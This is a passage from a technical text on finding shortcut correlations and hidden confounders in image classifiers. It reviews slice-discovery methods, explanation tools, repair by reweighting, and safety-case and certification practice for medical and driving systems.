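Surgical video also needs a rule for whether frames from the same operation count as separate cases. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on several rounds of consultation with 92 experts to catalogue mistakes in testing surgical AI and recommend better practices. The mistakes involve the data, the choice of performance measures, and how researchers combine and report results. A review of published papers found them to be widespread. The paper's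 experiments show that ignoring the order of frames and which operation each frame came from can understate uncertainty, hide critical failures and change which algorithm ranks best.

Treating frames from the same operation as independent would also distort an audit. An invented dataset has 10,000 frames from each of 20 operations, ten filmed with camera A and ten with camera B. If seven of the camera A operations and three of the camera B operations had a complication, the camera's utility is 0.12 bits. An imbalance at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the camera and the complications were unrelated. But an auditor who treats the 200,000 frames as independent would get a very narrow confidence interval around 0.12 and might conclude that the link is certain.

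Estimated detectability can be too high for a similar reason. If frames from one operation are in both the training and held-out parts, a predictor can identify the camera from details specific to that operation, without having learned what distinguishes the cameras. The auditor should therefore keep all frames from one patient in the same part and calculate the uncertainty from the number of patients.

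## Searching for failing subgroups nobody labelled

A dataset audit can rank only the attributes that somebody recorded. Slice discovery starts from a model's errors instead. A program searches the test set for groups of similar images on which the model does badly. The k-means clustering that separated pneumothoraces with and without drains was an early version of this search. Later algorithms also use the labels and predictions, and some describe each group in words.

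The program receives a trained model and a set of labelled images, usually held out from training. Each group it returns should have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning a person could say what its members have in common. "Benign moles with a ruler" would be a useful result. A random set of misclassified moles would have an even higher error rate, but a developer couldn't learn from it what to fix.

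### How Domino groups errors and describes them

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present an algorithm of the same name with three steps:

1. Embed: a network such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, converts images and phrases into lists of numbers in one shared space. A picture of a dog lands close to the phrase "a photo of a dog".
2. Slice: a mixture model sorts the images into groups by their appearance, their correct label and the prediction of the model under test.
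3. Describe: the program searches a long list of phrases for the ones closest to each group.

The mixture model assumes that every image belongs to one of 25 groups, and that each group has a typical appearance, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program adjusts the groups step by step to maximise this quantity:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. P(j) is the share of images in group j, and the other terms measure how typical the image is of that group. The exponent γ sets the weight of labels and predictions relative to appearance.

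Eyuboglu and colleagues use a strong setting, γ = 10. Suppose a model wrongly calls a benign mole malignant, and the image fits two groups of equal size equally well in appearance and label. The model predicts "malignant" for 90% of the images in one group and 10% in the other. With γ = 1, the image is nine times as likely to belong to the first group. With γ = 10, it is about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) times as likely. Each group therefore tends to contain a single kind of error. A lower γ gives groups that look more uniform but may contain fewer errors.

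Domino returns the groups whose labels and predictions differ most. To describe a group, it averages the embeddings of the group's images, subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class, and finds the phrases whose embeddings are closest to the result. If the most common class is benign moles, for example, the subtraction removes what benign moles share, so the remainder should reflect what distinguishes the group.

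In the post *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu and colleagues apply the Domino method to a common image network that they used to detect cars. The network had an AUC of 0.998 but made 155 errors on 50,000 photographs, and scrolling through those errors revealed no obvious pattern. Domino's groups included car interiors, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, but another group was incoherent.

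### Planting slices to count the misses

Nobody knows every group on which an ordinary model fails, so nobody can count how many a program has missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 test cases in which they knew one failing group in advance. They altered existing datasets in one of three ways and trained a model on each:

- In 202 cases, a subclass was rare, making up 1% to 10% of its class.
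- In 327 cases, a subclass had wrong labels for 1% to 30% of its images.
- In 706 cases, the label correlated with another attribute, with a correlation coefficient of 0.2 to 0.8.

The post works through one case of the last kind. The researchers chose celebrity photographs so that neckties and eyeglasses correlated at 0.8, then trained a network to detect neckties. Its specificity was 99.1% overall but 51.9% for people with glasses. The published code seems to compute the second figure from false alarms instead of correct answers, which would make the actual specificity 48.1%. Either way, the network was wrong about roughly half of the people who wore glasses and no tie. Given the high overall specificity, this group can have made up at most about 2% of the people without ties. Domino found the group, and the ten most typical images in it all showed people with glasses and no tie.

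That measure, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted slice, is called precision-at-10. Across all the cases, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, compared with 24% for the best earlier method. It missed the rest even though the researchers had chosen slices that people could easily describe. In tests on natural images, Domino's top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

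Some of these misses may understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can also fail on groups that nobody planted, and an algorithm gets no credit for finding one. Scores were often higher in the team's tests with simulated predictions, whose errors were random outside the planted slice.

Domino's mixture model did much better than earlier algorithms on rare and mislabelled slices in natural images. On correlation slices, which matter most for finding shortcuts, it did worse than a simple baseline that only sorts the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This makes sense for the necktie network, because if it relies on glasses, most of its false positives will be people with glasses and no tie. A developer who looked through the false positives would see the pattern without a clustering algorithm, provided it is visible to people.

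Domino's descriptions also depend on what people write about images. CLIP is a poor choice for X-rays, so the researchers trained other networks on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. In the simulated tests, one of these networks reached an average precision-at-10 of 0.765, compared with 0.695 for the best network trained on images alone. But the method relies on the reports mentioning the possible shortcuts. A radiologist may well mention a chest drain, but has no reason to describe the typeface of a side marker or the way a scanner compresses its files. Domino might still group such images together, but its list of phrases would probably not contain the right description.

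Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give developers a false sense of security. They advise using it in addition to tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

### Making the shortcut stronger first

Large networks often learn the shortcut for typical images and memorise the exceptions. Such a network makes few errors on its own training data, so an algorithm has few errors to group. *FACTS* ("First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice"; Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) trains a second, cruder network to rely more heavily on the shortcut.

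They do this with strong weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. The penalty limits the network to learning a simple rule. If the ruler is easier to recognise than the melanoma, the network will learn to detect the ruler.

The researchers don't know in advance how strong the penalty should be, so they try several values and choose the one for which the network's confidence in the correct label varies most within each class. In the invented mole dataset, 400 of the 500 malignant images contain a ruler, but the researchers don't need labels for the ruler to make this choice. A network that has memorised everything might give each malignant image a 0.99 probability of being malignant, so the variance is 0. A network that relies only on the ruler might give 0.9 to the 400 images with one and 0.1 to the other 100, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1)²,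 or about 0.10.

Yenamandra and colleagues measured the effect on NICO++, a collection of everyday photographs. They selected images so that each of six classes usually appeared in one setting, such as birds on grass. The strong penalty increased the difference in accuracy between typical and atypical training images from 0.001 under standard training to 0.23.

FACTS then clusters each class's images separately, using CLIP embeddings and the crude network's full scores, not just its final answers. The table compares the precision-at-10 of FACTS, Domino and Failure Directions, which draws a boundary between a model's right and wrong answers. The percentages show how often each setting appeared with its usual class.

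| Dataset | Atypical groups to find | Failure Directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 30 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 30 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 30 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

FACTS ties with Domino when there are one or two groups to find, but it scores more than twice as high on NICO++. The comparison with Failure Directions is less meaningful because that method returns only one group per class. Each class in NICO++ has five atypical groups, so its score can't exceed 0.20.

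Most of the gain comes from the crude network's scores. Clustering on those scores alone reached 0.58 on the most skewed version of NICO++, compared with 0.38 for CLIP embeddings alone. Yenamandra and colleagues also got 0.38 when they combined the embeddings with only the network's final answers, as Domino does. When the network gets an atypical image right but with low confidence, only the scores show the low confidence.

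FACTS depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the real signal. If a disease is obvious and the scanner leaves only a faint trace, the penalty will strengthen the network's reliance on the disease. It also assumes that no image contains more than one spurious attribute, whereas X-rays from two hospitals can differ in markers, compression and positioning at once. Because FACTS examines a crude network rather than the finished model, it can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but a certifier would still have to test whether the finished model uses it. FACTS also requires the training data, which many manufacturers keep secret, while Domino needs only the model's predictions on a set of labelled images.

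### Tests with several blind spots

The Domino team judged a group by its ten most typical images, which gives little information about how much of the failing subset the group covers. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to say whether a picture contained a square. To create a blind spot, such as "pictures with a square and a circle", they mislabelled every training image of that kind. Because they had designed every feature of the pictures, they knew all of each network's blind spots and could also count false discoveries.

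A returned group counted only if at least 80% of its images came from one blind spot. An algorithm discovered a blind spot if such groups together covered at least 80% of that blind spot's images. Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with real photographs from COCO and lowered both thresholds to 50%. They could not calculate false discoveries there, since networks trained on real photographs may have other blind spots.

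| Algorithm | Blind spots discovered, simple shapes | False discoveries, simple shapes | Blind spots discovered, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the team's own algorithm, compresses the tested network's internal features to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence and clusters the result. Even PlaneSpot missed about half of the blind spots in real photographs, despite the easier standard.

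All four algorithms did worse when a network had more blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse on narrower blind spots, and in the real photographs "elephants with people" was harder to find than "zebras". Earlier evaluations had mostly planted one blind spot at a time, so they probably made the algorithms look better than they are. Medical datasets may contain many shortcuts, and some of the most dangerous cases, such as an untreated pneumothorax in a particular kind of patient, are narrow.

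The experiment has an important weakness as a test for shortcuts, because Plumb and colleagues planted the blind spots with wrong labels rather than a misleading correlation. They say it is unknown whether such blind spots resemble natural ones. They also had to discard the networks for 25 of the 90 main configurations with real photographs, because those networks failed to learn the intended blind spots.

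### What people conclude from a slice

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera, Plumb and another colleague then studied the people who use these tools. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, gave each student 12 groups of 20 photographs from COCO, and asked where the model was failing. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors. The students didn't know which was which.

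This produced 180 hypotheses, such as "broccoli on pizza". To check one, the researchers gathered up to 40 photographs that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the student's description |
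|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Domino clearly helped, but the improvement with PlaneSpot was not statistically significant, even though PlaneSpot had outperformed Domino on planted blind spots in real photographs. A high discovery rate therefore doesn't guarantee that people will draw the right conclusion. The result is more credible because the researchers' own algorithm came second.

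The students also found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, but this did not indicate that they had described a real weakness. The number of photographs that matched a description was almost uncorrelated with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms.

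These algorithms can mislead users because they look for errors. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras that appear with people. An algorithm could collect only the other 10%, and a user would see a coherent group in which the model always fails. The user might then spend months collecting photographs of zebras with people, even though the model already recognises most of them.

The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three of them looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. Johnson and colleagues conclude that users should test every hypothesis on new images before acting on it. The study used students looking at everyday objects, so it can't show how radiologists would do with X-rays. Radiologists know much more about their images, but the cues may be much less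 obvious.

### From a bad slice to its cause

Even a correct hypothesis identifies only where the model fails, not why. A car detector may miss car interiors because its training data contained too few of them, because some labels were wrong, or because it relies on a road in the background. More photographs of interiors would help in the first case, relabelling in the second, and photographs of cars away from roads in the third.

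The cause of a network's errors on a slice can be hard to establish. If the network raises many false alarms for benign moles photographed with a ruler, it may be reacting to the ruler or to the worrying look of the moles that doctors choose to measure. Both causes would produce the same slice. Paired photographs of the same mole with and without a ruler, similar to the pairs in the ink study by Winkler and colleagues, can distinguish them.

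When Olesen and colleagues studied performance gaps between men and women, slice discovery pointed to chest drains as a possible cause. They later ran a test with equal shares of drains in both sexes, which gave better evidence about the cause than the slice alone.

Language models may help form hypotheses about why a slice fails. UNMASK, a recent method, uses them to generate candidate shortcuts for causal testing. This seems sensible because a wrong candidate wastes only one test. But a language model can generate only candidates it can put into words, so it will probably miss traces of image processing that nobody has described.

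### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

Explanation methods instead examine how a model reaches its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, so in principle they can reveal a shortcut that has not yet caused an error. Heatmaps had exposed models' reliance on the source tags on horse pictures and the side markers on X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether such methods also work for someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

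They planted a shortcut in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. It was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty. The researchers counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

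- Heatmaps of the important pixels.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", affects the output.
- Influence functions, which list the training images that contributed most to an answer.

The heatmaps did highlight the tag when it was present. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the faulty network's heatmaps for tagged hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the sound network's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images, and that network hardly used the tag. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. The blurred background was hard to detect with heatmaps or TCAV, even for someone who knew about it.

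To imitate an unsuspecting user, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from faulty and sound networks on images without the tag. They conclude that the heatmaps would not have alerted anyone, but their results are less clear. Three of the four heatmap methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. However, a developer usually has no sound network to compare with. The test is also strict, since a real test set from the same hospital would contain tagged images, and a user might notice the tag in their heatmaps.

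The team's user experiment avoids this problem of interpretation. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
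|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty model, though the explanations did make them more hesitant, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. Only participants who had received both a warning and TCAV's results tended to reject the model. TCAV requires the user to name the concept in advance, so it can only confirm a problem the user already suspects.

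*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how far this conclusion extends. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on shortcuts that the user doesn't know about, and argues that some may be effective at detecting them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, because an explanation can contain enough information to distinguish a faulty model from a sound one, but a person may miss it.

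One way to reduce that problem is to sort the heatmaps with a program, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they found the blue padding around aeroplane pictures. Their clustering resembles slice discovery, but it groups images by how the network reached its answer rather than by whether the answer was wrong. Someone still had to look at the cluster and recognise the padding.

### Repairing a shortcut after finding it

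Once a developer knows about the ruler and has recorded whether each training image contains one, the simplest repair is to reweight the images. The invented dataset has 400 malignant images with a ruler, 100 malignant without, 100 benign with and 400 benign without. Giving each image in the two large groups a weight of 0.625 and each image in the two small groups a weight of 2.5 brings every group's total weight to 250. The ruler then predicts the diagnosis correctly only 50% of the time, while the mole's appearance still does so 75% of the time, so training favours the mole's appearance.

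Without labels for the ruler, a developer can try to infer the small groups from a model's errors. Yenamandra and colleagues discuss several methods that do this. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with more weight on the images the first got wrong. If the first network relies only on the ruler, it misclassifies exactly the 200 images in the two small groups. Counting each of those images four times balances the data, just as a developer could have done with the labels.

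This works only if the first network's errors match the small groups. If that network has memorised every training image, it makes no errors and there is nothing to reweight. If it judges by the mole, it makes errors on difficult or mislabelled moles, and the second round of training would concentrate on those. Amplifying the shortcut first helps, but not enough to replace group labels. On the most skewed version of NICO++, it raised the average precision for picking out atypical training images from 0.14 to 0.31, where a perfect ranking would score 1.

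The right multiplier in the example is 4 only because the ruler agrees with the diagnosis four times as often as it disagrees. A developer who hasn't recorded which images contain a ruler can't calculate that ratio. They also can't check whether the repair worked, because that requires measuring accuracy on malignant moles photographed without a ruler. Labelling the ruler in a test set of a few hundred images would take modest effort and make this check possible, even if the training images remained unlabelled.

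Strong correlations and small datasets make every version of this repair harder. If the ruler matched the diagnosis in 99% of the 1,000 images, each small group would contain five images, and each would have to count as much as 99 ordinary ones. A large network could memorise the ten exceptions and keep using the ruler for everything else. Collecting new images of malignant moles without a ruler would help much more than improving the formula.

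Fixing one blind spot can also make a model worse on others, as often happened in earlier experiments that Plumb and colleagues cite. A developer who repairs a shortcut should therefore run the search again afterwards.

### When no test image breaks the pattern

Suppose that every malignant mole in the test set is photographed with a ruler and no benign one is. A network that relies only on the ruler classifies every image correctly. Domino searches for groups whose labels and predictions differ, and there are none. FACTS searches each class for images that the crude network has trouble classifying, and there are none of those either. Repair methods that rely on the network's errors also have nothing to use. Slice discovery can therefore expose a shortcut only if some of the available images contradict it.

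A test set may contain too few exceptions to form a recognisable group. If one image in 1,000 breaks the pattern, a test set of 2,000 images will contain about two exceptions. Even ten would require about 10,000 images.

Images from another hospital may break the pattern more often, but researchers at MIT found that good average results at a new hospital can hide subsets of patients on which the best models do worst. It therefore makes sense to search the external test data for failing groups too, rather than rely on the overall AUC alone.

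Methods that change the input work even when the data contains no natural exceptions to the correlation. They create the missing case by swapping the markers on two X-rays, drawing ink beside a mole or, as CADET does, removing a road user from a planner's input. For the mole network, a developer could paste a ruler into 100 benign images and count how many classifications change. This would expose the shortcut even if the network had a perfect test score, but only a developer who already suspected the ruler would try it.

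## Arguing that no unrecorded confounder remains

A shortcut may remain even after a developer has audited every recorded attribute, searched for failing slices and edited the test images without finding another. The audit covers only attributes recorded in the dataset, the slice search needs examples that break the correlation, and image editing needs someone to suspect the feature. This limitation matters most for the data sufficiency argument, the part of a safety case which claims that the training and test data are good enough for the stated use. An unrecorded confounder, one for which the dataset holds no label or metadata, can make that claim false even when every check passes. "Confounder" is used loosely here to include effects of the label and products of selection, because a certifier has to worry about them as much as about common causes.

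### What certification guidance asks of data

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building safety cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. In the third stage, developers write requirements for the data under four headings. The last column of this table gives invented examples of misleading links that could satisfy the requirements under each heading.

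| Property | Example in the guidance | A link that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data match the intended use | X-rays come from the machine types found in UK hospitals | One of those machines serves mostly emergency patients |
| Completeness: the data cover the expected variation | Driving images include sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting | At night, every pedestrian stands under a street lamp |
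| Accuracy: labels and measurements are right | Labels mark the edge of each pedestrian nearest the road | Every correctly labelled pedestrian is on a sidewalk |
| Balance: the data have a suitable distribution | Both sexes are well represented | Most of the sick men and women come from one hospital |

The developers then produce development data to build the model and internal test data to check it. A separate team collects verification data to find realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers don't see the details of the verification data, so they can't adjust the model to individual examples. A log records how everyone collected and processed the images.

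The top claim of the resulting argument is that the data are sufficient. It is supported by the claims that the requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible and that the data meet them. An unrecorded confounder mainly threatens the claim about the requirements, because data can meet every requirement even when none of them addresses the confounder. The suggested evidence for that claim is expert review and statistical analysis.

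Hawkins and colleagues never mention confounders in the data stage, an omission that matters in one of their later examples. A developer trains a model on real and simulated images to tell safe driving situations from hazardous ones. The simulated set contains a higher share of hazards, because they are difficult or impossible to stage on a road. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the model might overfit to noise in the images. But the simulator's visual style would also predict "hazardous", much as the image source predicted COVID-19. A held-out test with the same mix of images would not reveal that the model was relying on that style.

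Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, and to take measures against any they find (European Commission, *Article 10*, text consolidated as of 27 July 2026). They must also formulate their assumptions about what the data represent and identify relevant gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A hidden confounder could count as a bias or a gap, but the article doesn't use the term or specify what evidence would rule one out.

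These duties don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by the safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I, it is 2 August 2028.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), comes closer to the problem because it covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that developers must look for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as test the known ones. Developers estimate how likely a vehicle is to meet the unknown ones and accept the remaining risk only if it is small enough. A learned shortcut could cause such a scenario, but the process concerns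 dangerous situations on the road, not correlations in the training data.

### A complete safety case and its blind spots

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and published the whole safety case. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that don't resemble the training data. SMIRK's stated operating conditions are deliberately narrow: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

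The safety case contains 20 data requirements, grouped under the four AMLAS properties. The evidence for them includes code reviews, the simulator's record of each pedestrian's position, and plots of distance, position in the image and colour. The team also compared the mix of men, women and children with Swedish accident figures. Most of these checks concern one variable at a time, and none tests whether something other than the pedestrian's appearance predicts the label.

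One such cue was the presence of an object. In the development data, 98.02% of images showed a pedestrian, 1.75% were empty and 0.23% contained a cylinder. A network that classified anything on or beside the road as a pedestrian would therefore have been right for 99.8% of the images with an object. Borg and colleagues found that the cylinders were essential for teaching the network to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes.

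The cylinders didn't solve the problem. On the internal test data, the network raised 444 false alarms within 80 metres, mostly for cones and spheres. The team divided this by all 105,588 images at that range and reported a rate of 0.42%, above the 0.1% limit. But only 4,095 of those images had no pedestrian, so the network gave a false alarm in about one in ten pedestrian-free images. The anomaly detector rejected all the shapes and cut the overall rate to 0.012%, which met the requirement.

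That remedy had a cost, which is visible in the results for the verification data. The team had kept the eight simulated people apart, so none of the three in this dataset appeared in the development data. The only man was a road worker, and the counts for men are therefore the counts for him:

| Pedestrian | Images | Missed by the network | Missed after adding the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
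| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Nearly all of the child's misses were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. The road worker's were almost all within 50 metres. Subtracting the other two pedestrians' misses from the published total leaves at least 2,591 for the road worker, or about 9% of his images at that distance. The requirement allowed 7%, and the system met it because the average across all three people was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues report a separate check for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the road worker.

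The anomaly detector probably treated work clothes as an anomaly because its development data contained only casual and business clothes. The consequences are less clear, because a miss in one image doesn't necessarily prevent braking. In the 25 system tests with pedestrians, SMIRK always started braking at the first possible moment and avoided a collision in 23.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their negative examples are weak. They point out that nothing appears in a simulator unless somebody scripts it. This should make hidden variables easier to control than on a real road, since the scripts record almost everything that varies. It also means that the scenery and the overhead sun hardly vary, so we can't tell from the data whether the network depends on them. Borg and colleagues don't argue the point either way in the safety case.

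### Why the data can't show that a confounder is absent

The invented hospital-marker example showed that the same four counts can come from a common cause or from an effect of the disease. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally in *ZIN* that no algorithm can determine from inputs and labels alone which features belong to the concept.

Their example has two cues, the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, both cues match the label in 6,375, only the shape matches in 1,125, only the colour in 2,125 and neither in 375. Two different processes could have produced exactly these counts, each by mixing images from two equally large sources. The table shows how often each cue matches the label.

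| Process | Cue | Source 1 | Source 2 | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape determines the label | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour determines the label | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The two processes look identical in the mixed data, and more images would only confirm the same percentages. Recording the source of each image would make the difference obvious, because the real cue, unlike the misleading one, is equally reliable in both sources.

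Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested networks on new images in which the misleading cue matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy when shape is the real cue | Accuracy when colour is the real cue |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the sources | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the recorded sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeds on the first dataset because its built-in assumption about which cue is misleading happens to be right. On the second dataset the assumption is wrong and EIIL removes the real cue, which a developer could not tell from the images and labels. A developer who tried only the first dataset could mistake EIIL for a solution to missing records.

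*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) describes the same problem for graph data, such as molecules. Two methods that infer the missing sources did worse than standard training on such data. The assumptions that would make such inference possible also cannot be verified without further assumptions.

The proof doesn't rule out using other knowledge. Lin and colleagues show that extra information, such as the time or place of each recording, can be enough under certain conditions. An engineer also knows that a sidewalk is not part of a pedestrian, but that kind of knowledge helps only with cues that somebody can name.

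Even recorded sources have to differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study this in a simplified mathematical setting with linear relationships and normally distributed data. They measure the diversity of the sources by γ, the largest difference between sources in the average value of a misleading feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the real signal. In one version of their model, the number of images needed from each source is proportional to:

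k(d − k) / (mγ²)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is how many carry the real signal, and m is the number of sources. Doubling the number of sources halves the images needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the diversity cuts the total to a quarter. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse sources can be more informative than many similar ones. They also warn that sources can differ greatly in one feature and barely in another. Ten hospitals with different scanners but the same use of chest drains would reveal little about a network's reliance on drains.

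A safety case can support the claim that any remaining unrecorded confounders are unlikely to cause more than a stated amount of harm under stated conditions, but not the stronger claim that the data prove there are none. Evidence for the weaker claim has to come from how people collected the data, from interventions and from tests on new cases.

### Collecting data by coin flip

Randomisation is the only common method that deals with causes nobody has thought of. On a test track, staff can set up the camera, parked cars and lighting for each scene, then flip a coin to decide whether an actor steps into the road. The coin determines the label, and nothing already in place can influence the flip. Weather, lens dirt and every unrecorded detail of the scene are therefore unrelated to the label except by chance.

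A hospital can't randomise who gets pneumonia, but it can assign patients to scanners at random, so that the choice of scanner no longer depends on how ill they are. This is weaker than randomising the diagnosis because it removes only the correlations that arise from the choice of scanner. Researchers can also isolate one artefact by staging the images, as in the photographs of the same moles with and without ink.

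Randomised data can help even when it is only part of the dataset. In experiments with synthetic data, *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) compares different mixtures of ordinary observations and data from interventions. Models of every size relied less on spurious correlations as the share of interventional data grew. For a given mixture, larger models seemed less affected, whereas Steinmann and colleagues had considered oversized models especially prone to shortcuts. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because their data was synthetic.

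The coin flip doesn't prevent confounders from being introduced afterward. If the actors always wear reflective vests, or an assistant stands nearby whenever somebody crosses, the network can learn to rely on the vest or the assistant. Staff should therefore keep the same people and equipment around the empty scenes, and vary the actors' clothes.

Chance can also leave an imbalance, especially when there are few flips. Suppose half of all scenes have a wet road. With 200 scenes that include a pedestrian and 200 that don't, the share of wet roads will usually differ between the two groups by no more than about 10 percentage points. With 20 scenes in each group, the usual limit is about 31 points. As with frames from the same operation, filming more frames per scene doesn't lower either limit.

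Randomised trials on a test track show what the detector can do without helpful surroundings. Their main weakness is that they can't show how it performs on a street in situations that the staff never staged.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which the legitimate signal is missing, so any remaining accuracy reveals a shortcut. Epidemiologists use the same logic when they check whether a treatment seems to affect something it can't affect. For images, the usual test is to remove the object, as Bissoto and colleagues did with moles.

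The coin-flip trials allow a cleaner test that needs no editing. A camera photographs each prepared scene before the flip. Developers label each photograph by whether a pedestrian later appeared, and train a new network to predict the label. Because the photographs are taken before the flip, the AUC should be 0.5. A clearly higher AUC on held-out scenes would mean that something had gone wrong, such as staff choosing the scene after seeing the coin.

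The same test is harder to interpret on ordinary street recordings. Pedestrians are more common near shops and crossings, so a network could legitimately predict them from empty scenes. Running the finished detector on the empty scenes and counting its false alarms gives more direct evidence of whether it depends on the surroundings.

A result near 0.5 is reassuring only if the test could have detected a problem. With 200 scenes of each kind, the 95% range around an AUC of 0.5 is roughly 0.44 to 0.56, so a weak cue could still be present. The network might also be too small to find a cue that the real detector uses. Removing the pedestrian also removes everything attached to them, so this control can't reveal reliance on clothing or on an actor's shadow.

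### Independently collected test data

An external test can reveal cues that don't carry over, and it can also put a bound on the harm from cues that nobody has identified. If the test encounters are a fair sample of the encounters in actual use, the miss rate includes the effect of every shortcut.

Passing a larger test supports a stronger claim. If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. No misses in 300 encounters therefore supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

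Such a test can easily miss a rare weakness. If the detector always fails in a situation that makes up one in 1,000 encounters, there is a 74% chance that the 300 don't include it. Independent data can also contain the same misleading link, as the chest-drain and COVID-19 studies found. The team collecting the data should therefore look for places where familiar links are likely to break. Those cases need separate scores because they don't represent ordinary use.

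The independence of verification data depends on who sees the results as well as where the data were collected. If developers see the results and try again until the system passes, the data gradually become another tuning set. The AMLAS rule of hiding verification data from developers reduces this risk, but each repeated attempt still reveals something about the data.

### Sensitivity analysis and the E-value

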